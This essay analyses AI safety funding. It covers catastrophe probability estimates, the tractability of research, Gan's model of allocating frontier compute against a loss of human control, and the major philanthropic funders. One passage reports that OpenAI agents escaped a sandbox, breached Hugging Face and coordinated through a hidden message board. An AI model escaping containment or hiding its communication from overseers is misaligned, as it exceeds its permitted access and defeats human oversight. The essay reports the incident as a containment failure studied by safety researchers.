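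Finally, the percentages are averages of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. If 80 of 100 experts said 5% and the other 20 said 87.5%, the average would be 21.5%, though nobody believed anything close to that. The panel disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each rated the risks they had chosen to study. People are also tempted to put a few points in each box when a scale has five, which may be part of why even toxic content and fraud got at least 5%. The study is good evidence that many specialists take very large losses by 2030 seriously, but weak evidence about the chance of a million deaths.

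### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters have given much lower figures, though for a much larger catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions), according to an EA Forum post the institute co-wrote. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates of the chance of AI causing one by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% in the tournament and a follow-up.

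Different definitions of catastrophe could explain the whole gap between these numbers and the Delphi panel's. If deaths follow a power law with exponent α, raising the threshold by a factor of 800 makes the event 800ᵅ times as rare. An exponent of about 0.6 turns 21.5% into 0.35%, and one of about 1.15 turns it into 0.01%. Both exponents are plausible, so the panel and the forecasters could have the same severity distribution in mind. The comparison is rough, because the panel's catastrophes didn't have to involve deaths.

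Saeri and colleagues also say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. Their example is a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the panel's, so the agreement does little to support the panel's estimates.

Experts and superforecasters disagree even when they answer the same question. In one forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki's page *Forecasting Research Institute*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much, although they had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other. In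 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, to find out why they disagreed.

Their forecasting records so far don't settle who is right. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, superforecasters on average gave the advances that happened a 9.7% probability, and experts gave them 24.6%. This is some reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk less weight, though not a strong one, because someone can be better at predicting AI progress without being better at predicting whether it will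 kill people.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the wave that Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, it asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity and also about a smaller AI harm event, in some cases under different assumptions about AI progress. Asking about two sizes is a real improvement. If someone gives probability p₁ to a harm of size s₁ and a smaller probability p₂ to a larger harm s₂, then, for small probabilities, the exponent they are implicitly using is

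α = log(p₁ ÷ p₂) ÷ log(s₂ ÷ s₁)

Anyone can then compare that exponent with the ones from cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and ask the forecaster to explain a difference.

Even the lowest of the 2022 figures would make catastrophes the larger part of expected harm. A 0.01% chance over about eight years is roughly one in 80,000 a year. Multiplying that by 800 million deaths, valued at $10 million each, gives an expected loss of $100 billion a year, ten times the hypothetical funder's figure for moderate harms. But people who estimate 0.01% may not be able to tell it apart from 0.001%, which would make the two kinds of harm equal. A funder who ignores very small probabilities would disregard both estimates.

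### Between fraud and a million deaths

Dividing harms into moderate ones and catastrophes leaves out everything in between. Some classifications have a middle level. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), for example, distinguishes incidents, serious incidents and disasters. But Grey and Segerie go from local harms, which affect up to hundreds of thousands of people, to catastrophes, which affect about a tenth of humanity. An AI-enabled attack that killed 50,000 people in several countries would have no obvious place in their scheme.

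Some cyber losses fall in this middle band. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted organisations around the world, at an estimated cost of $1.7 billion. That is far more than any ordinary fraud, but nearly 6,000 such failures would be needed to equal the loss from a million deaths. Even the $200 billion event that Henderson and colleagues expect once every two centuries would equal only 2% of that loss.

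The middle band could account for more of the expected loss than advocates of focusing on either moderate harms or catastrophes assume. Suppose it runs from $400 million, which is 10,000 times the minimum in the power-law table, to $10 trillion. With an exponent of 1.2, it accounts for 14% of the loss, seven or eight times as much as catastrophes do. With an exponent of 1, it accounts for over a third. Catastrophes reduce it to a small share only when the exponent is well below 1, and even at 0.74 it still accounts for 9%.

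There are signs that harms of this size are becoming more common. In MIT's tracker, incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, while all reported incidents rose by 56%. High-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk also increased sharply in 2024, though not everyone exposed was necessarily harmed. Both trends depend on the unreliable severity ratings. Trout and colleagues think that incidents are becoming rarer relative to how much people use AI, while the largest single losses are growing. If so, the exponent is falling, and total incident counts would be the wrong measure to track. They warn that insurance stops working if the tail is heavy enough, because each new policy adds more exposure to a huge loss than premium to cover it.

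Middle-sized events also happen often enough to test forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups in the 2022 tournament expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. By then it will be clear whether they were right. But a decade without a catastrophe that kills 800 million people would hardly show whether 0.01% or 0.35% was the better forecast of one.

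Adding a middle band to the invented problem changes the division. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an AI-related disaster that costs $100 billion, so its expected loss is $10 billion, the same as for moderate harms. Suppose too that its tractability (1.5%) and what others already spend on it ($200 million) are halfway between those of the other two categories. The best split is then about $56 million for catastrophes, $33 million for the middle band and $11 million for moderate harms. Most of the middle band's money comes from moderate harms, whose share falls by two-thirds. Their returns were diminishing most slowly, so a small rise in the return required of the last dollar in each category cuts their funding a lot. A funder that kept to two categories would have to put the $100 billion disaster in one of them, and the choice would depend on whether it defined catastrophes by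 the Delphi panel's financial threshold or by a million deaths.

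## How much harm additional research can prevent

Even a funder that knew the size of every expected loss would need to know how much of each loss research could prevent. That amount is given in the invented problem, but for real research, funders have to estimate it from evidence, which differs greatly between frequent moderate harms and rare catastrophes.

### Measuring a fall in moderate harms

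The best evidence that research has reduced a moderate harm is a measured fall in incidents, larger than any that would have happened anyway. The FBI has only one year of separate figures for AI-related scams, and several more years of counts may not help much. In the invented problem, spending the whole $100 million on moderate harms prevents about 0.6% of the yearly loss. An equivalent fall in the FBI's 22,364 complaints would be about 130. Such a count typically varies by about 150 through chance alone, and growth in AI use would change it much more.

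A funder should measure a project's effect in the setting where it operates. Suppose a bank shows a new scam warning to a random half of its 200,000 customers. If 1,000 customers who weren't shown the warning lose money to scams, compared with 800 who were, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank can then estimate how much loss the warning prevents per dollar spent.

Direct tests can show that a safeguard is easy to defeat, as when *60 Minutes* researchers got past Character.AI's restrictions on minors by entering a false age. But they didn't measure how many children the restrictions protected in practice, which a funder would need to know.

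### Indirect signs for catastrophes

Researchers cannot directly measure how much their work reduces the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the yearly probability were 0.1% and research halved it, the average wait for a catastrophe would rise from 1,000 years to 2,000, and both are too long for anyone to observe the difference. Researchers have to rely instead on test results, near misses and expert judgement, such as the Delphi panel's estimates for its mitigation scenario.

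In a near miss in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had coordinated through a hidden message board, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). OpenAI brought in researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days investigating on its premises. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, partly for work on controlling AI systems that might misbehave.

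The breach is good evidence that containment failed, and the investigation shows that an earlier grant helped pay for people who could study the failure. Neither shows how much risk the grant removed. A redesigned sandbox that contained similar agents in researchers' tests would be better evidence.

METR's staff were not very surprised by the breach, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. That is slight evidence of good judgement, though a forecast published beforehand would be much stronger evidence.

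### Dollars per 0.01 percentage point of risk

Some funders summarise tractability as the cost of reducing catastrophe risk by 0.01 percentage points. In the invented problem, reducing one year's risk of a $10 trillion loss by that amount prevents $1 billion of expected loss. Since the first dollar spent prevents about $1 of expected loss, the first such reduction costs about $1 billion, and later ones cost more as returns diminish.

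Writers who publish figures for reducing existential risk often confuse what a reduction is worth with what it costs. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written some years before it was posted, gives the example of headphones that might be worth $6,000 to their owner, though nobody should pay that much if an excellent pair costs under $500. Open Philanthropy once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction, apparently to compare such work with global health. A funder could accept that value and still reject a project costing $10 billion per 0.01 points because a cheaper one was available.

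NunoSempere estimates the cost itself from four inputs:

- the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points
- it has 300 to 10,000 members
- each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year
- they have worked for 3 to 7 years on average

Multiplying the last three inputs gives the community's cost so far. At the geometric midpoint of each range, 1,732 people × $102,000 × 4.6 years is about $810 million. The midpoint for the reduction in risk is 0.14 points, so removing 0.01 points costs about $58 million. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their midpoints.

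| Input | Cost per 0.01 points at the low end of the input | At the high end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed so far | $813 million | $4 million | 200 |
| Size of the community | $10 million | $332 million | 33 |
| Yearly cost per person | $39 million | $84 million | 2 |
| Years worked | $38 million | $88 million | 2 |

The assumed reduction in risk is the input that matters most and has the least data behind it. A funder can count researchers and look up their salaries, but the calculation has to assume how much risk they have removed, which it was supposed to help the funder find out. NunoSempere's final range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with the top almost 700 times the bottom. SoGive, which commissioned the work, thought the community might have removed more than 2 points.

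The estimate is also an average over past work. NunoSempere argues that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, probably does at least as well as the average because it selects talented people. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how well a fund would do if it had to allocate another $100 million.

Other sources in the debate imply much higher costs. Those in the table follow from figures given earlier for what $1 billion would achieve.

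| Source | Catastrophe | Cost per 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere | Existential | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill | AI catastrophe as bad as extinction | $10 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley | Five billion deaths, from any of several causes | $40 billion |
| Jones, baseline | AI kills everyone | About $900 billion |

Greaves and MacAskill, and Shulman and Thornley, deliberately chose cautious figures, which explains part of the gap. NunoSempere would reject most projects that cost more than about $3 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. At that rate, removing a 100% risk would cost roughly as much as employing tens of millions of people for decades, so a higher price suggests that even a worldwide effort couldn't solve the problem. The estimates in the last three rows are all above this limit.

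For extinction, the disagreement over cost may not matter much. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, at $10 million each, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $8 trillion, far more than $10 billion or $40 billion. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the same reduction is worth $1 billion. It would return about $17 per dollar spent if it cost $58 million, but only 10 cents per dollar if it cost $10 billion, much less than work on fraud.

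### Gan's model of computing power

A laboratory can also improve safety by devoting computing power to safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leading laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

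At "full speed", capability research gets 50% of the computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is then 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At each moment, the danger per month is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e⁻ˢ

where h is the danger of having models of the current capability in use, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger. Each month, S grows by

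σ × [½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)]

where σ is the productivity of safety research. Half of the usual learning happens even if the laboratory gives safety research no computing power, and doubling the share from 5% to 10% raises learning by only about a fifth.

Gan then lets the laboratory take computing power from customers, as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. Capability research continues at its usual pace.

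| Policy | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% | 58% |
| Front-loaded increase | Over a third at first, falling to 5% halfway to the final capability level | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under the last two policies. Front-loading does better because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger, rather than only what remains later. Customers also lose less from an early cut, when the laboratory has less computing power and its models are worse. Slowing capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point at this budget.

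### The assumed effect of a pause

Gan has no measurement of σ and sets it with a judgement about a pause. The AI Futures Project put the probability of catastrophe at 40% if developers had to make a case that their systems were safe before proceeding. Gan applies the 40% to a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start during which safety research continues with its usual 5%, and calls this a modelling choice. For the pause to lower the probability from 75% to 40%, σ has to be about 0.086 a month. A year of ordinary safety research then removes

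1 − e^(−12 × 0.086) ≈ 64%

of all later danger. That is a very productive year, and the model's main result depends on it.

| Assumed probability after the pause | Later danger removed by a year of ordinary safety research | Probability with front-loaded safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 43% |
| 40% | 64% | 51% |
| 50% | 51% | 58% |

Even in the most pessimistic row, a year of research is assumed to remove half of the later danger. Gan also tests much less productive research while leaving the underlying dangers unchanged. At a quarter of the original productivity, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 98%, and raising the safety share to 14.5% lowers it by only about one percentage point, compared with 17 at the original productivity.

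Gan reports a milder case in which front-loaded safety research lowers the probability from 25% to 14%. This result doesn't independently support the first, because Gan chose the assumed effect of the pause, a drop from 25% to 10%, to remove the same proportion of the total danger as before. Front-loading therefore removes just under half of the danger in both cases.

In its main case, the model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continues at full strength, the constant increase still leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. The advice to spend early is better supported than the figures of 51% and 14%, because front-loading beat a constant increase under every set of danger assumptions in Gan's robustness tests. Both figures depend on the assumption that a year of safety research could remove 64% of later danger.

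### People, projects and computing power

Estimates of what research can achieve also assume that more money will produce more research. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said in August 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough people. According to 金融界, METR had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The invented funder's $100 million would pay about 200 people at that salary for a year. If they all came from other safety organisations, the field would gain almost nothing. AI companies are competing for the same people, and Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that these companies are drawing professors and students away from universities.

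Funders need skilled staff too. JulianHazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. At $1 billion, each would have to place an average of roughly $17 million to $33 million a year. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said a lack of grantmaking staff had held back its technical safety funding. But when the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

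Funding may soon grow faster than the supply of people or projects. According to TNW, the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since done so. The money could also disappear quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how much safety funding would shrink if AI companies lost 80% of their value. A fund that expects both a glut of money and a possible crash should probably spend some of the money on training people, whose skills would outlast the crash.

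Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* asks founders to start new projects on safety problems that "no one owns". This is sensible if ideas and founders are scarcer than money, but a new organisation needs time to hire and produce results. Returns could therefore fall faster in the short run than the logarithmic formula in the invented problem implies.

Computing power limits what researchers outside AI companies can do. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for studying models that anyone can download. These credits are enough for many experiments, but Gan's front-loaded policy needs a third of a leading laboratory's computing power, which only the laboratory or a regulator could redirect.

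### Automated safety research

If AI systems can do research, a funder short of people can buy computing power instead. For Gan's paper, for example, Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft, while Gan, the sole author, directed the work and checked all the output. An economist working alone can now explore far more versions of a model.

Automation hadn't ended METR's staff shortage by August 2026. Automated research tools also speed up capability research, so evaluators have more models to examine and less time for each. People still have to decide which questions matter and whether an answer is right. If one researcher can supervise ten automated projects, it becomes easier to find enough people to run experiments, but the shortage of people with good judgement may get worse.

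A funder might also save its money until better models make safety research cheaper. Gan's main case excludes this possibility by assuming that the productivity of safety research stays the same, even though better models make capability research ten times as fast for the same computing power by the end of the takeoff period. In a variant where safety productivity rises steadily with capability, it would have to more than triple over the period before it could make sense to shift safety research later relative to customer use. An increase that large seems possible if AI can automate most of the work. But waiting is risky, because the laboratory would have to rely on increasingly capable models to do the research meant to show whether those models can be trusted.

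### Safety work that backfires

Some safety research may increase the risk it is meant to reduce. NunoSempere isn't sure that the AI safety community has done more good than harm. By warning that AI would be powerful, the community may have attracted people who wanted that power, and the closely related rationalist community was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the past effect was large, it is weak evidence about the next grant, because nearly everyone in the industry already knows that AI is powerful.

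Safety research can also speed up capabilities directly. Gan considers a case in which each unit of computing power spent on safety advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. In the model, the constant increase in safety research then ends the 18-month takeoff period about six days earlier. Even if safety research advanced capability as much as capability research does, the period would end only about four weeks earlier. Direct acceleration is therefore a weak objection to ordinary safety research, though a single discovery that made models much more useful could matter far more than these average effects.

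Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model able to find and repair software flaws can also help attackers exploit them. It wants researchers to test whether training can improve defensive skills, such as detecting attacks, without improving offensive ones much. A funder could require grantees to measure both kinds of skill.

False assurance is harder to detect. A test that halves the chance of missing a dangerous model does no good if the company trusts it so much that it releases twice as many risky models. Exaggerated claims about research can have the same effect. Replying to Braun (2026) in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a commenter called Buck wishes that people working on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how models work internally, had described their progress more carefully. Buck thinks the field was probably bad for AI safety overall, mainly because it took people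 away from better work.

NunoSempere, by contrast, gives interpretability as an example of research with little potential for harm. The two views are compatible, since harmless research can still waste the time of scarce researchers. Braun wants researchers to be more ambitious and thinks that jobs and funding discourage ambition. A funder that supports only unobjectionable work may therefore miss the projects with the largest possible benefits.

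### Halving A in the invented problem

In the hypothetical problem, A determines how much loss a given proportional increase in effort prevents. Halving the average value of A for catastrophes moves almost the whole budget to moderate harms, as in the argument about feedback. Smaller changes also shift the split considerably.

| Effectiveness of catastrophe research | A | Best amount for catastrophes |
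|---|---|---|
| A third higher than assumed | $134 million | $100 million |
| As assumed | $100 million | $67 million |
| A quarter lower | $75 million | $37 million |
| Half | $50 million | $0.4 million |

Any one of several ordinary doubts would halve A. Removing the first 0.01 points of risk might cost $2 billion instead of $1 billion, a small difference compared with the 700-fold range in NunoSempere's estimate. Or there might be a 25% chance that the research does as much harm as it would otherwise do good, which would halve its expected benefit (75% − 25% = 50%). If half of every extra dollar only raised salaries, the best split would be almost the same.

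An error in A reduces the benefit by less than the change in the split suggests. If the funder keeps its original split and A is really $50 million, it prevents $46.6 million of expected loss a year instead of $57.5 million. If it gives everything to moderate harms and A is really $100 million, it prevents $57.5 million instead of $72.4 million. Either mistake loses about a fifth of the possible benefit. Giving $37 million to catastrophes would prevent 4% less than the best split if A is $100 million and 6% less if A is $50 million.

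Doubts about the effectiveness of research on moderate harms matter just as much. If that research is half as effective as assumed, but research on catastrophes is as effective as assumed, the whole budget should go to research on catastrophes. If both are half as effective as assumed, the best split doesn't change.

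## How funders divide their money

In the invented problem, other funders spend three times as much on moderate harms as on catastrophes. Real philanthropists who fund work on AI probably spend more on catastrophes. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, mostly to prevent catastrophes. Ten foundations concerned with AI's other effects on society have together pledged an average of $100 million a year.

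### The largest funders in 2025 and 2026

The table covers philanthropy only, not the safety budgets of governments and AI companies. Some of the amounts are grants and others are plans or pledges, so adding them up wouldn't give a meaningful total.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Harm mainly addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed | 2025 | Catastrophes |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected | 2026 | Catastrophes |
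| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million directed | 2025 | Catastrophes |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $177 million directed | First half of 2026 | Catastrophes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million allocated | 2025 | Catastrophes |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million planned, not all for AI | 2026 | Misuse of AI, and conflict between AI systems |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million programme | 2025 | Both, through academic research |
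| OpenAI Foundation | Part of a $1 billion pledge | 2026–27 | Both |
| Humanity AI | $500 million pledged | Five years from late 2025 | Moderate harms, among other social effects |

The $1 billion figure for Coefficient Giving comes from the funder's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). It covers technical safety research, security and field-building (training people and supporting the organisations they work for). Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to this work in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

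AI's share of its giving has risen too. The 2025 figure was about a third of the roughly $1 billion that Berger reports for all causes. In September 2026, Smith wrote that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion that year, which would make AI's share about half. But AI and the GiveWell commitment would use all of that, leaving nothing for farm animals or for biosecurity, which had already received more than $150 million. At least part of the explanation is that some of the AI money is for later years. A grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and one of $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. The total may also have grown since Smith wrote.

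Coefficient Giving is expanding so fast mainly because its staff increasingly think that AI could transform society within a few years, and because they expect much more money to reach the field soon and want organisations to grow before it arrives. To move faster, the funder has removed some checks, so a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Speed is valuable if dangerous systems are close, but fewer checks probably let through more weak grants.

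Grantmakers don't usually calculate marginal returns to reach this balance between causes. Coefficient Giving does have a common standard that each dollar should do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving originally took up AI safety because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". This is the expected-loss argument, which doesn't establish how much of the loss the next dollar prevents.

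The other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. The total it has moved to AI work since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, so two-thirds of the money moved in the last six months. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, also pays for work on animal welfare and democracy. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, puts more of its AI money into beneficial uses of AI and faster progress than into safety.

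The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mostly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $34 million in 2025. About 86% of this went to AI and most of the rest to biosecurity. Some of the 89 recipients do several kinds of work, so the amount for AI could be between $28 million and $31 million. Only about $160,000 went to work on other global catastrophes, although the fund used to support more work on nuclear war. Work on AI may therefore have drawn money away from work on other catastrophes as well as from work on moderate harms.

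Older funding figures are out of date. 80,000 Hours estimates that all donations to AI safety in 2017 came to about $9 million. Coefficient Giving gave about $46 million in 2023. A funder that used the 2023 figure to judge how neglected the field is now would be wrong by a factor of about 20.

### Money for present harms

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar. In October 2025 they pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation. The security area includes moderate harms from driverless cars and automated credit decisions. Much of the other work, such as protecting artists' work from theft or improving how schools use AI, has little to do with safety. If the five areas received equal shares, security would get $20 million a year.

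Humanity AI awarded its first $8 million from a shared fund in May 2026, as described in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). It set aside another $10 million for an open competition. Recipients of $500,000 each include:

- DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute
- the AI Now Institute, for research on how AI affects workers, the climate and government
- the Center for Democracy and Technology, for advocacy on civil rights
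- TechEquity, for work on economic harms caused by the technology industry

Other grants pay for journalism, an art and technology project, and public discussions of AI in libraries. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million, 320 times the size of each of the $500,000 grants. It funds Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions.

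The difference partly reflects the kind of work each side pays for. A civil-rights group needs lawyers and policy staff, while alignment research also needs computing power and people whom AI companies want to hire. A civil-rights group could therefore do useful work on a smaller budget, but the budget is still very small for a field that has to deal with discrimination, workplace surveillance and unsafe products across a country.

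The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is harder to place on either side. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a pledge, made in March 2026, of at least $1 billion over a year for jobs, curing diseases, "AI resilience" and further programmes. Beaty (2026) covers the same pledge under a headline that mentions only lost jobs, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. The foundation has also awarded $50 million to community organisations, including $40.5 million to 208 groups that can spend it as they like.

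AI resilience is the part most relevant to safety. It covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so the same programme could pay for defences against engineered pandemics and for research on chatbots and teenagers. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* presents it as the foundation's next major programme after life sciences and jobs. Life sciences received a first $100 million in April. Counting the whole $1 billion as safety money would greatly overstate the funding for work on either kind of harm.

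Philanthropic figures also omit indirect work on moderate harms, such as banks' fraud detection and whatever consumer and civil-rights groups spend on AI from their general budgets. Philanthropic spending is imbalanced, but these figures don't show how all spending is divided.

### Why totals disagree

Estimates of how much donors have spent on AI safety in total differ severalfold, mostly because people count different things. 80,000 Hours guesses that the total was under $5 billion by mid-2026. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of the field, had earlier counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors, according to Fortune (2025). The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, says that donors centred on Coefficient Giving have spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion.

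Double counting is the simplest problem. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anyone who adds FAR.AI's $30 million to those funders' totals counts much of the money twice.

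Regranting, in which one funder gives money to another to distribute, makes this worse. Resolution, for example, will pass on a small part of its grant to other researchers. If Coefficient Giving gives $1 million to an intermediary, which gives all of it to a laboratory, the three organisations can each truthfully report $1 million, and their reports add up to $3 million. A donor and an adviser such as Longview may also both count the same gift.

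A careful count would follow each dollar to whoever finally spends it. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, makes this easier by listing both funders and recipients. But it draws on public sources, so a count that relies on it will miss unannounced grants.

Many totals also include money that has been promised but not yet spent. Seven months after the $500 million pledge, Humanity AI's shared fund had awarded $8 million, or 1.6% of the pledge. That figure slightly understates progress, because the member foundations also make their own grants towards the pledge, including $10 million from the MacArthur Foundation. Grants can also be conditional. Of Resolution's $160 million, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

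Large gifts can distort funding totals for years. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. A count of donations would include the entire gift in that year, while a count of spending on AI work would include only what the institute has spent on it since, a difference of hundreds of millions of dollars. Another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed in 2022, and many recipients had to return their grants. A list of its announced grants would include money that never paid for any research.

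Estimates of safety funding differ most because definitions of safety differ. 80,000 Hours says that Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025, while the funder's own figure is $351 million. The funder's figure may leave out policy work, since its description mentions only technical research, security and field-building. The gap could also come from counting the $65 million for biosecurity that year, which would bring the total to $416 million.

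The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion probably includes a lot of money unrelated to AI. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion since it began, much of it for global health. According to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the Bull Moose report puts donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at a little over $611 million, about a tenth of that total. The blogger who quotes the article calls the article's presentation deceptive, which seems fair if readers are meant to think the whole $5.9 billion paid for warnings about AI.

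Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion by late 2025 is compatible with the estimate of under $5 billion by mid-2026 from 80,000 Hours, which supports the field and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The two disagree more about what the money is for. Weiss-Blatt describes hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, while 80,000 Hours also describes research, training and public information. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's work to argue that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. A funding total can't show that, because people could distrust AI for their own reasons while donors also paid groups to criticise it.

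### The Anthropic and OpenAI share listings

Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It has pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, to a public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their own shares. Roughly half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching programmes, and early employees could get three dollars in matching funds for each dollar they gave, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October, before any listing of OpenAI's shares.

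The forecast of $40 billion a year in new giving comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May that the two listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give away $37 billion. 80,000 Hours cites a later estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year and expects billions for AI safety if even a small fraction goes there. At the low end, 1% would be $370 million, about a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and AI safety would need more than 5% to receive $2 billion.

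Most of the money may well go elsewhere. Anthropic expects to continue much of its safety research inside the company, and has suggested AI's effects on jobs as one use for the benefit fund. Donors who made their fortunes from AI could prefer medicine or education. But 80,000 Hours says hundreds of people at the two companies are worried about AI safety, and a few very rich employees could double the field's budget on their own.

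New money from AI companies could also make safety research less independent. A researcher whose salary comes from Anthropic shareholders may hesitate to publish a finding that could lower the share price, even if no donor interferes. Older foundations have less at stake in any one company, which gives them a reason to fund outside testing and investigations, where independence matters most, even if total safety funding is growing.

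### If AI companies lose value

Safety funding now depends partly on the success of the AI companies whose products it is meant to make safer. TNW describes independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If Anthropic and OpenAI each lost 80% of their value, Anthropic's 5% pledge would fall from $75 billion to $15 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake from $130 billion to $26 billion. Chen suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and of Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also depend heavily on AI.

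A commenter on Chen's questions reported that Claude put the chance of such a crash within two years at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. A 10% chance of losing 80% reduces the expected value of the money by only 8%. The practical damage could be much greater, because an organisation that doubles its staff because of a pledge may have to lay people off if the pledge shrinks. Grantees can protect themselves by keeping reserves, and donors by selling some of their shares early.

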